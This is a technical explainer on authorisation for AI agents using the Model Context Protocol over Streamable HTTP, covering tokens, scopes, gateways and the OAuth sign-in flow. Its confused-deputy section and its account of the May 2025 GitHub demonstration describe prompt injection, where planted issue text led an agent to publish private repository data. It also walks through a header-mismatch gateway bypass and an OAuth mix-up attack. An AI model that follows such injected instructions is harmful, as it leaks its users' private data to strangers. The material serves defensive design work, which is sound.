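# Authorisation, consent and least privilege for AI agents that call tools over Streamable HTTP

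## What agents, tools, tokens and Streamable HTTP are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, mostly calls to other software, and reading the results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for making those calls, released in late 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It lets one agent use mail, code, files and databases at many different services. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers. Streamable HTTP is the part of the standard that specifies how to exchange MCP messages with remote servers using ordinary web requests.

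Whoever connects an agent to a service has to decide what the agent may do there. Authorisation means recording and enforcing this decision. Consent is the user's agreement that a named program may receive certain permissions. Least privilege is the principle, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for computer systems in 1975, that a program should hold only the authority its present job needs. The quickest way to get an agent working is often to skip all this and give it a long-lived key that opens the whole account. Little besides the model's own judgement then limits what the agent does with the key.

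### From a model's choice to a tool call

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one code repository, `billing-app`. Her account holds 40 repositories, which the agent reaches through an MCP server with 50 tools. Some tools read issues and files, while others merge code, change settings or delete repositories.

The language model can't do any of this directly, because it only produces output for other software to interpret. The program around it, the host, does the rest. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on tools, describes the exchange. The host's MCP client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host gives the model this information along with the developer's request. The model then writes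 a tool's name and arguments, here `list_issues` and the name of the repository. The client turns that into a `tools/call` request, the server carries it out, and the host adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model writes its answer.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tools to call based on its own interpretation of the context. It also states that a human who can refuse a call SHOULD be present, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation but not a requirement.

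The MCP server relies on two other parties. An authorisation server signs the developer in, records what she agrees to and issues the access token, the credential the client presents to the MCP server. A downstream service is any service the MCP server must call to do its work.

| Party | In the invented case | What it knows or holds |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer | Her account, and what she wants done |
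| Host | A desktop assistant | The whole conversation; it shows her any prompts |
| MCP client | The part of the assistant that connects to this one server | The access token |
| MCP server | The service with 50 tools | Each call as it arrives, and a credential for the downstream service |
| Authorisation server | The sign-in service | Her consent, and the tokens issued under it |
| Downstream service | The code host's own API | The 40 repositories |

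Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and it leaves consent and security policy to the host. This protects the developer's privacy, but it also means that the server, which is best placed to refuse a call, generally has no information about what the developer asked for.

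### One request, line by line

The request below is based on the sample in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). It uses the invented client, tool and arguments, and adds the `Host`, `Authorization` and `Accept` lines.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: code-server.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
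Mcp-Name: list_issues
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": {
      "repository": "billing-app",
      "state": "open"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "desktop-assistant",
        "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
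      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line addresses the message to the server's single MCP endpoint, where the client sends every message as a new POST. `Authorization` carries the access token. The client must send the token with every request and must never put it in the URL's query string, which servers and proxies routinely log. `Accept` lists two content types because the server may answer with either one JSON object or a stream of events, which gives Streamable HTTP its name. The stream contains progress reports first and the result last.

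The `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat fields from the JSON body, so load balancers, gateways and monitoring tools between client and server can read them without parsing the body. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can use these headers to authorise requests as well as route them. For example, the developer's employer could refuse every call to `delete_repository` at the edge of its network, even if the server would allow it.

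Such a rule can be bypassed if the header and body differ. A request with `list_issues` in the header and `delete_repository` in the body would pass the gateway, and the server would then delete the repository. So any server that reads the body must compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020. Earlier revisions did not require this check, so the Model Context Protocol transport page advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to reject requests with an older version number or none.

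A server's developers can also mark a tool parameter with the property `x-mcp-header`. The client must then copy the parameter's value into a header as well, such as `Mcp-Param-Repository: billing-app`, and a gateway could restrict the agent to one repository without reading the request body. Developers should not mark parameters that contain passwords or keys, because every intermediary can read the headers.

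The body is in JSON-RPC, a simple convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. The `id` lets the client match the response to its request. The model chooses `name` and `arguments`. The `_meta` block holds the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports. Any client can write any name there, so the name is useful for statistics but doesn't prove who is calling.

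No standard field in the request records what the developer wanted. The server can check that the token is valid and the arguments are well formed, but it cannot determine from this message whether the developer asked for the issues of `billing-app` to be read or the model introduced that step along the way.

### No handshake and no session

Up to revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, a client calling a tool over Streamable HTTP first sent an `initialize` message, and the server replied with a session identifier. Each later request carried that identifier and had to reach the server instance that had issued it. Revision 2026-07-28 removed the handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own token, protocol version and client details, and any instance of the server can answer it. The post on the release candidate shows the two sequences side by side (Model Context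 Protocol, 2026).

MCP dropped sessions more for scale than for security. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes how sessions tied each client to one machine, which made it harder to run MCP servers across a large cloud. The change also simplifies security, because a server can no longer rely on the protocol for a record that it has already admitted a client. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, credentials are now an input to each request rather than part of the connection's state.

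Applications still need to keep state between calls, such as a half-finished database transaction. A server can create an identifier for the transaction, return it as a tool result, and let the model pass it back as an argument in later calls. The identifier is then plain text in the model's context. If the server accepted the identifier alone as permission, anyone who obtained it could access the transaction, so the guidance for servers with authenticated users is to check on every call that the caller is authorised to use that identifier.

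Older clients and servers will be in use for some time, and the new revision describes how a client may fall back to the `initialize` sequence when it connects to an older server. A server that supports only the new revision should ignore any session identifier it receives.

### Tokens, scopes and audiences

MCP's authorisation scheme is based on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service without sharing their password. In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the protected resource and the MCP client is the program asking for access.

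The word `Bearer` in the request above means that the token works for whoever presents it. The server does not require proof that the sender is the client that first received the token. A copy taken from a log file or a stolen laptop therefore works until the token expires or someone revokes it, which is a major reason for short token lifetimes.

A scope is a named permission attached to a token. A token with the scope `issues:read` might let its holder only list and read issues, so a call to a tool that merges code would fail. The service that defines a scope decides how much it covers. In the invented case, `issues:read` covers the issues in all 40 repositories, so the developer's token limits the agent to listing and reading issues but lets it do so in every repository when it needs only one.

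A token's audience is the service the authorisation server issued it for. Suppose the agent also connects to a calendar server run by someone dishonest. If the code server accepted any valid token from the same authorisation server, the calendar's operator could present the token it receives to the code server and read the developer's code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* prevents this by requiring every MCP server that uses the scheme to accept only tokens issued for itself.

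### How much of this MCP requires

The same page makes authorisation OPTIONAL for MCP implementations, and those that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the OAuth scheme. A remote server can therefore comply with the protocol without requiring a token. The page on tools does require servers to "implement proper access controls", but the operator has to judge what counts as proper, and a public weather service and a payroll database will need different controls.

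A host can also start a local MCP server, which runs as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output, a transport known as stdio. Such servers SHOULD NOT use the OAuth scheme and should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a variable into which the user has pasted a key. The rules above on scopes and audiences do not apply to that key. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), by the protocol's two lead maintainers, proposes running Streamable HTTP over stdio for local servers too. That would leave a single transport, but would not by itself settle where a local server gets its credentials.

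The rules are also new. The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. Revision 2025-03-26 added one based on OAuth 2.1 and introduced Streamable HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, revision 2025-06-18 moved user sign-in and token issuing from MCP servers to a separate authorisation server, and required clients to name the server for which they wanted a token. Revision 2025-11-25 changed how clients discover the right authorisation server, to match the internet standard RFC 9728 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Revision 2026-07-28 requires clients to check which authorisation server a response came from whenever the response names one, forbids them to reuse one authorisation server's client credentials at another, and deprecates the older method by which clients registered themselves automatically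 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*). That revision is still in force, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Valid tokens do not guarantee that a call serves the person who granted them. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gives the classic account of why. A compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. It also wrote debugging output to any file its user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user did not, and the operating system could not tell on whose behalf the compiler was acting. A program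 with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

An agent is especially prone to the confused deputy problem because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one run of text. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts text into something the model will read, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Suppose `billing-app` is a public repository, and a stranger opens an issue there asking whoever is summarising the page to first copy a file from the private repository `payroll` into a comment. If the model complies, the client sends two well-formed calls with matching headers and a valid token for the right audience. If that token has full access to the account, both calls pass every check, because the developer could have made them herself.

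The MCP server can become a deputy of the same kind. It calls the downstream service with its own credential. If that credential gives access to more than the developer is allowed to see, she can get data through the server that the code host would refuse to give her directly.

The amount of harm depends on the agent's reach, which is all the operations and resources its authority lets it touch, whether or not the task needs them. If each of the 50 tools could act on each of the 40 repositories, the reach would be 2,000 tool-repository pairs. The summary needs one pair, or perhaps two if comments require a separate tool. If the token had been limited to `issues:read`, the server would have refused both the call to read the payroll file and the call to post the comment, although the limit would not have stopped the model from obeying the stranger.

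## Choosing who holds the credential

The stranger's instruction in `billing-app` can do harm only if the agent is authorised to carry it out. The first decision in setting up an agent is therefore who holds the credential and what it gives access to. The model that writes a tool call never needs to see the credential, because other software attaches it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who makes a request, the actor that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. A developer who pastes a key into the chat loses the separation between the model and the credential.

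An attacker can copy a leaked credential and use it from their own computer, or use a prompt injection to make the agent misuse a credential that hasn't leaked. Many precautions help with only one of these dangers. For example, if the host keeps a key in the operating system's encrypted store, the key is hard to steal, but the host will still attach it to any call the model writes.

### Four places to keep it

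| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | What it opens | How long it lasts | What the user agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static credential in the agent's environment or context | The agent, and usually any program running under the same user account | Everything the key allows at the service, with or without the MCP server | Until it expires or someone revokes it | She created the key, but approved no particular client |
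| Static key sent by the host | The host and the MCP server | Everything the key allows | Until it expires or someone revokes it | She gave the key to this host |
| Delegated token for one server | The host and the MCP server | The granted scopes, at that server only | Usually a short time, though the client may be able to renew it | A named client and stated permissions |
| Gateway or server with the real credential | The gateway's operator; the agent's side holds at most a token for the gateway | The operations the gateway exposes | As long as the operator decides | Depends on whether the gateway asks each user or uses a shared account |

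GitHub offers both static keys and sign-in for its MCP server. The static keys are personal access tokens, which a user creates in her account settings and copies to wherever she needs them. For the version that runs on the user's machine, GitHub (2026) suggests putting the key in an environment variable or a `.env` file. Some hosts, such as the code editor Windsurf, require the key itself in a configuration file.

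GitHub advises setting the permissions on such files so that only the user's account can open them. This keeps out other people who use the computer, but does little to stop an agent that can run shell commands, because the agent normally runs under the user's account and can open the file or print the variable. Other local MCP servers can often do the same. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that they run with the same privileges as the client, so one malicious package could collect every key in the file. Once the agent has read a key, it can call the service's API directly, bypassing any limits the MCP server places on its tools. The same variable is much less dangerous with a chat assistant that has no shell or file access, because the assistant can't read the key.

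The host can instead hold the key and add it to each request. The configuration below follows GitHub's sample for the editor VS Code, with the invented server's address:

```json
{
  "type": "http",
  "url": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "headers": {
    "Authorization": "Bearer ${input:code_key}"
  }
}
```

VS Code prompts the developer for the key, hides it as she types, and fills in the placeholder. The model receives neither the header nor the key. The MCP server receives the key and can use it at the downstream service without the agent. When GitHub runs both the MCP server and the API behind it, no other company gets the key. If another company ran the MCP server, the developer would be giving that company her GitHub key.

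If she leaves out the `headers` entry, and both host and server support sign-in, the host instead obtains a delegated token for that one MCP server after she signs in and approves the client. A thief who copies the token can't use it on other servers, provided they check the audience, and it soon expires. GitHub (2025) said sign-in is more secure than personal access tokens because it uses short-lived credentials and renews them automatically.

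To renew its access, the client exchanges a second secret, the refresh token, for new access tokens without asking the user again. This makes a refresh token more valuable to a thief than an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for public clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that can't reliably keep a secret of their own.

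A gateway keeps the real credential off the user's machine. The developer's employer could run one as an MCP server with only two tools, one to list the issues of `billing-app` and one to read them. The agent would present a token for the gateway, and the gateway would call the code host with a separate credential, since MCP forbids it to forward the agent's token. Someone who stole the agent's token could only read that repository's issues, and only until the token expired. The gateway can also hold a safer credential than a permanent key. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*).

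The gateway is a new service to run, and it may hold credentials for many people. If it reaches the code host through a shared company account, no user has consented to anything at the code host, and the gateway itself must determine what each user may see.

In January 2026, GitHub announced a mode that lets a company run one shared MCP server (GitHub, 2026). The server uses the user's token sent with each request, or a key stored on the server if the request has none. If such a key is in place and there is no other access control, anyone who can reach the server could act with the key owner's authority by leaving out the token.

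Replacing a key in the environment with a delegated token or a gateway gives a good deal of protection against credential theft. It protects against a misled agent only to the extent that the new arrangement permits fewer operations. A delegated token with full access to the account expires sooner than a static key, but until then the agent can do just as much damage through the server's tools.

Some limits protect against prompt injection but not against token theft. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, shows a header, `X-MCP-Tools`, that the host can use to limit which tools the remote server offers. An injected instruction can't bring back the missing tools, because the model doesn't write the headers, but a thief with the token could send requests without that header.

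### Counting the reach

The developer's request needs two read-only tools in one repository, one to list issues and one to read an issue with its comments. An account-wide credential gives the agent 2,000 tool-repository pairs, and the request uses 2 of them.

| Limit | Pairs | What an injected instruction could still achieve through this server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 40 = 2,000 | Copy `payroll` into a public comment, or delete any repository |
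| The two read-only tools | 2 × 40 = 80 | Read the issues of all 40 repositories, but publish nothing |
| One repository | 50 × 1 = 50 | Change or delete `billing-app`, but read nothing from `payroll` |
| Both | 2 × 1 = 2 | Read the issues of `billing-app` |

Limiting the tools divides the reach by 25 and limiting the repositories divides it by 40, so applying both limits divides it by 1,000.

The number shows excess better than it measures danger. The 50 pairs in one repository include permission to delete it, while none of the 80 read-only pairs allows any change. Parkinson and colleagues reflect this difference in illustrative weights of 1 for a read, 3 for a write and 9 for an administrative action, but stress that such weights are policy choices, not probabilities of harm.

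The same is true of GitHub's actual server. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a classic personal access token (an older type of GitHub key) with the broad `repo` scope gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Their worked example has 50 repositories, which again makes about 2,000 tool-repository pairs. The server's read-only mode would remove the writing tools and leave about 24 × 50 = 1,200 pairs. That reduces the agent's reach by only 40 per cent, but the agent can no longer publish anything through the server.

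A limit written into the credential holds whichever route the agent takes, because the code host enforces it. Suppose the developer instead puts an account-wide key in the environment and tells the MCP server to offer only the two read-only tools. The agent can then reach only 80 pairs through the server, but if it can also run shell commands and read the key, it can reach everything the key opens.

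### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

The attack in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) took much the same route as the invented attack on `payroll`. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant, which offers security software for agents, set up a demonstration account with a public repository (a simple Pacman game) and several private repositories with personal information. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

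Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, and Invariant opened one containing instructions for the agent. Willison quotes the start of it in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In the issue, Invariant praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and proposed to fix this by first reading the README files of all the author's repositories. The issue contained no code and no request that looks like an attack. Invariant calls it an "About The Author" injection.

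The user then asked the agent, which used Claude 4 Opus, to do routine work on the repository's issues. While reading them, the agent found the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public Pacman repository. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained the names of private repositories, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

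By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions.

The attack used genuine tools and no stolen credential, and the server had no bug for GitHub to fix. *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works on the user's account. The post reports one successful demonstration but no success rate. Newer models may ignore injected instructions more often, but the credential would still permit the same calls if a model followed them.

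Parkinson and colleagues argue that a token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. GitHub offers static keys of this kind, called fine-grained tokens. Limiting the token to one repository or making it read-only would have been enough to break this particular attack. If the credential had covered only the Pacman repository but allowed writing, the agent could still have opened a pull request for the attacker, but it would have had no private data to include. If the credential had allowed reading everywhere and writing nowhere, the agent would have read the private files into the conversation and then failed to publish them through GitHub. This second case is less safe, because a host that also has a mail tool could send the files out by email.

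A short-lived delegated token with the same permissions would not have stopped the attack, since the calls came from the legitimate client, went to the right server and took place within one conversation. Removing surplus scopes from a classic key would not have stopped it either. GitHub's README lists the same scope, `repo`, as the requirement for listing issues, reading files and opening pull requests, so a key that can do the requested job can also carry out the attack. The server enables all three tools by default.

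Offering only the issue tools would have blocked the attack as Invariant ran it, by removing file reading and pull requests. But GitHub's issue tools can both read issues in private repositories and post comments in public ones, so grouping tools by subject doesn't separate reading from publishing. With a reworded injection, an attacker could still have made the agent copy private issues into public comments.

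Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but said that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents. Its own product can enforce a limit of one repository per session by comparing the repository and owner in successive calls and raising a violation when they differ. This would have stopped the demonstration at the first private file without changing the credential. However, the rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it can't stop an agent that reaches GitHub by a route the product doesn't monitor.

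### The case for static keys

Static keys persist partly because they work almost everywhere. A host can offer sign-in to GitHub's server only if its maker has registered an application with GitHub, whereas any host that supports remote servers should be able to send a key. A programmer using a software library can usually do this by setting one header. Keys also suit unattended jobs, which have no browser and nobody to sign in. If one team owns the agent, the MCP server and the data, an authorisation server is another component to maintain, even though there is no outside company to protect against.

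Sign-in also has risks, because during OAuth the client follows web addresses that the MCP server supplies. Model Context Protocol describes how a malicious server can use them to make the client contact machines inside a private network, or can replace the sign-in page's address with a `javascript:` address, which the client may execute if it doesn't check it first. A client that only sends a stored key skips the OAuth process.

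The best argument for static keys is that they can be narrow. A fine-grained key that could read only one repository would have protected a developer from the May 2025 attack, whereas signing in through OAuth and approving the `repo` scope would not have. GitHub's guide to moving from the local server to the hosted one presents signing in once and having the scopes handled for you as an advantage. This is convenient, but it gives users little reason to notice how much access they have granted.

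That argument is a good reason not to treat OAuth as safe in itself, but narrow keys are hard to keep narrow. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Each time, the user must create a new key by hand or widen the old one, and widening is easier. They cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, had more privileges than they needed. Static keys look most natural in settings much like these. With a delegated token, the client can start with few permissions and request another when a call needs it. GitHub (2025) recommended OAuth for most users when it introduced the remote server, partly to avoid overprivileged tokens.

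The other advantages of permanent keys are limited. OAuth can also issue tokens to programs that act without a user, so a permanent key isn't necessary just because there is no browser. Compatibility is a good reason to send a key from the host, but it justifies leaving the key where the agent can read it only if the host offers no other way.

In a closed system, whose text the agent reads matters more than who owns the servers. An internal agent that summarises customers' mail reads text from outsiders, and any of it could contain an injection. If the whole team shares one key, the service will also log every call under the same account.

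A static key is reasonable for something like a nightly job that reads the issues of one internal repository where only employees can write. The key should cover that repository alone, expire on a fixed date and stay in the host or a gateway, out of the model's reach. If the code host can't issue a key that narrow, a gateway can hold a broader key and offer only the two read-only tools for that repository.

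## Obtaining a token with the user's sign-in

A client that needs a delegated token often starts with only the server's address. The host's software carries out the whole exchange without the model, and the developer only has to sign in and approve the request in her browser.

The messages below follow the order in revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol. They connect the developer's desktop assistant to the fictional code server and omit routine headers.

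### Finding the authorisation server

The assistant begins with an ordinary MCP request that carries no token:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: code-server.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/list
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

The server refuses it, and the refusal contains the address of a document:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://code-server.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
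  scope="issues:read"
```

The `scope` value lists the permissions the client should ask for. The address leads to the Protected Resource Metadata, a short description of the MCP server:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://sign-in.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read"]
}
```

Some servers leave the address out of the refusal. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) then requires the client to try two standard locations, first the one that matches the path of the MCP endpoint (as above) and then the one at the root of the site.

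According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, this document exists so that the agent never has to guess or hard-code an authorisation server, and nobody can trick it into using the wrong one. This assumes the MCP server is trustworthy. A malicious server can name any authorisation server, which is how several of the attacks below start.

The client now adds a standard path to `https://sign-in.example` and downloads the authorisation server's own metadata:

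```json
{
  "issuer": "https://sign-in.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://sign-in.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://sign-in.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

The standard path is `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`. If the client finds nothing there, it tries the path used by OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard built on OAuth.

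The `issuer` is the authorisation server's identifier. If it is not identical to the address from which the client built the download URL, the client must discard the document. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a document from `attacker.example` that lists `https://honest.example` as its issuer.

### Identifying the client

An authorisation server must identify the program requesting access so that it can name the program to the user and send the result to the right place. OAuth uses a client ID to identify each program. Developers traditionally registered their programs by hand with each service, but an MCP host may connect to any of thousands of servers whose operators have never heard of it.

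| Method | Where the client ID comes from | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Someone registers the client with the authorisation server in advance | A company's own clients, or a service that insists on it | Manual work for every authorisation server |
| Client ID Metadata Document | The ID is the web address of a document that the client's maker publishes | Clients and servers with no earlier relationship | The maker needs a stable domain |
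| Dynamic Client Registration (deprecated) | The authorisation server issues a new ID on request | Older authorisation servers | The server accumulates records of clients, many of them inactive |

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that clients try these in the order shown, and ask the user to enter the details if none works. GitHub requires pre-registration, as a host's maker must register an application before users can sign in.

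The assistant's maker could publish this metadata document:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desktop Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

When the assistant presents that web address as its client ID, the authorisation server downloads the document. It checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly and that `redirect_uris` includes the URI where the client wants the result sent.

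Only someone who controls `assistant.example` can publish a document there, so the document is good evidence that the domain's owner approved those redirect addresses, but not that the client's name is genuine. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, warn that a malicious client can copy a better-known client's name or logo, and they recommend showing the user the domain as well. If the client's maker let the domain expire, whoever bought it next would also take over the client's identity.

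Authorisation servers can decide how much to trust an unfamiliar domain. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents, an open service can accept any client with an HTTPS address, and a protected service can accept only clients from listed domains. Parecki and Smith suggest intermediate options, such as showing an extra warning to the first 100 users of a new client.

Anyone can read the document, so it can't contain a password. The value `none` means the assistant has no credential of its own. A client that can protect a private key may publish the matching public key instead and sign its token requests.

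With Dynamic Client Registration, the client posts a similar description, not tied to a domain, to the authorisation server, which returns a new ID. Desktop and command-line clients that still use this method should identify themselves as such, because some servers otherwise treat them as websites and refuse redirects to the user's own machine. According to Model Context Protocol, this is the likely cause of many `redirect_uri` errors. Model Context Protocol can drop the method only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027, so the revision planned for March 2027 should still include it.

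When an MCP server moves to another authorisation server, a dynamically registered client has to register again, and a client with pre-registered credentials should show an error. A client that uses the address of a metadata document can use the same address at the new authorisation server.

### Signing in and collecting the token

Before it opens the browser, the assistant generates two random values, the code verifier and the `state`, and stores them with the issuer from the authorisation server's metadata. It then computes the SHA-256 hash of the verifier, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The encoded hash is the code challenge. The assistant puts the challenge into a web address and opens it (with line breaks here for display):

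```text
https://sign-in.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=issues%3Aread
  &state=k7Qx92mVtB
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcode-server.example%2Fmcp
```

The developer signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server then redirects her browser to `127.0.0.1`, an address that always means the computer itself, where the assistant is waiting on port 3000:

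```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=p4Rw8LsZ1c
  &state=k7Qx92mVtB
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Fsign-in.example
```

The assistant compares `state` and `iss` with its stored values. If both match, it sends the authorisation code directly to the authorisation server, without going through the browser:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: sign-in.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

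grant_type=authorization_code
&code=p4Rw8LsZ1c
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcode-server.example%2Fmcp
```

The response contains the token:

```json
{
  "access_token": "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "issues:read"
}
```

The assistant can now repeat its first request, and this time the server answers it:

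```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: code-server.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/list
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of web addresses, which browsers save in their history and may send to other sites. The code appears in an address, but it works only once.

### What fails without each safeguard

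The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The assistant has no credential of its own, so without PKCE anyone who got the code first could exchange it for a token. With PKCE, the authorisation server hashes the verifier in the token request and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. Someone who copied the code from a log can't exchange it because they don't have the verifier.

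PKCE's `S256` method hashes the verifier. PKCE also has a plain method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who could read the first web address would have the verifier. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* notes that `S256` is currently the only method that avoids this. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to stop if the authorisation server's metadata doesn't list any PKCE methods, because a server without PKCE might ignore the challenge and the sign-in would still appear to work normally.

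PKCE protects only the sign-ins that the genuine client started. An attacker can start a sign-in with their own verifier and the assistant's public client ID, then send the developer the link. If the authorisation server let the attacker choose the redirect address, her approval would send the code to the attacker. So the authorisation server must accept only redirect addresses that match, character by character, one the client has registered.

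Looser matching has led to real attacks. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client registers the pattern `https://*.somesite.example/*` to cover all its subdomains. A server that applies the pattern too loosely also accepts `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example`, which belongs to someone else. The one exception to exact matching is that the port number may vary for programs on the user's own machine, which can't always get the same port.

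The `state` value stops an attacker from getting the developer's assistant to accept the attacker's own authorisation code. An attacker could sign in to their own account at the code host, keep the resulting code, and set up a web page that sends the developer's browser to the assistant's callback address with that code. If the assistant accepted it, it would be working in the attacker's account and would save any private notes there. The assistant therefore discards any response without the right `state`. PKCE also prevents this attack, because the attacker's code doesn't match the assistant's verifier. For this reason, Lodderstedt and colleagues let clients rely on PKCE alone here, and MCP recommends `state` without requiring it.

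The `resource` parameter names the MCP server the client wants the token for, so that the authorisation server can set the right audience. Without it, the developer might receive a token that both the code server and the dishonest calendar server accept. The parameter ties her approval to the code server in the sign-in request, and ties the token to that server in the token request. Clients must send it even to authorisation servers that don't support it. It has no effect there, which is one reason the MCP server must also check each token's audience.

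### A mix-up attack

Even with these safeguards, an attacker who runs an authorisation server can get a token for someone else's service. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this a mix-up attack. The following example adapts their attack to the dishonest calendar server.

1. The developer adds the calendar server to her assistant. The server's metadata names the attacker's authorisation server, `https://login.calendar.example`, and the assistant records that address as the issuer.
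2. The assistant creates a verifier, a challenge and a `state`, and opens the browser at the attacker's sign-in address.
3. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the honest authorisation server, `https://sign-in.example`. It passes on the assistant's client ID, redirect address, `state` and challenge, but changes `resource` to the code server and requests scopes there.
4. The developer sees the genuine sign-in page of her code host, with a request from her genuine assistant. She approves it, and the honest server sends a code to the assistant.
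5. The assistant's record still has the attacker as the issuer, so it sends the code and the verifier to the attacker's token endpoint.
6. The attacker sends both to the honest server and receives a token for the code server.

An alert user might notice in step 4 that she asked for a calendar but is being shown her code host. But if she uses the same company sign-in for everything, the page may look normal.

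PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the assistant sends the attacker the verifier. The `resource` parameter doesn't either, because the attacker changes it in the sign-in request and writes its own token request. Checks on `state` and the redirect address also pass, because `state` comes back unchanged and the code goes to a registered address. Metadata documents make the attack slightly easier, since the assistant can use the same client ID at every authorisation server, whereas the attacker in Lodderstedt and colleagues' version has to replace one client ID with another in step 3.

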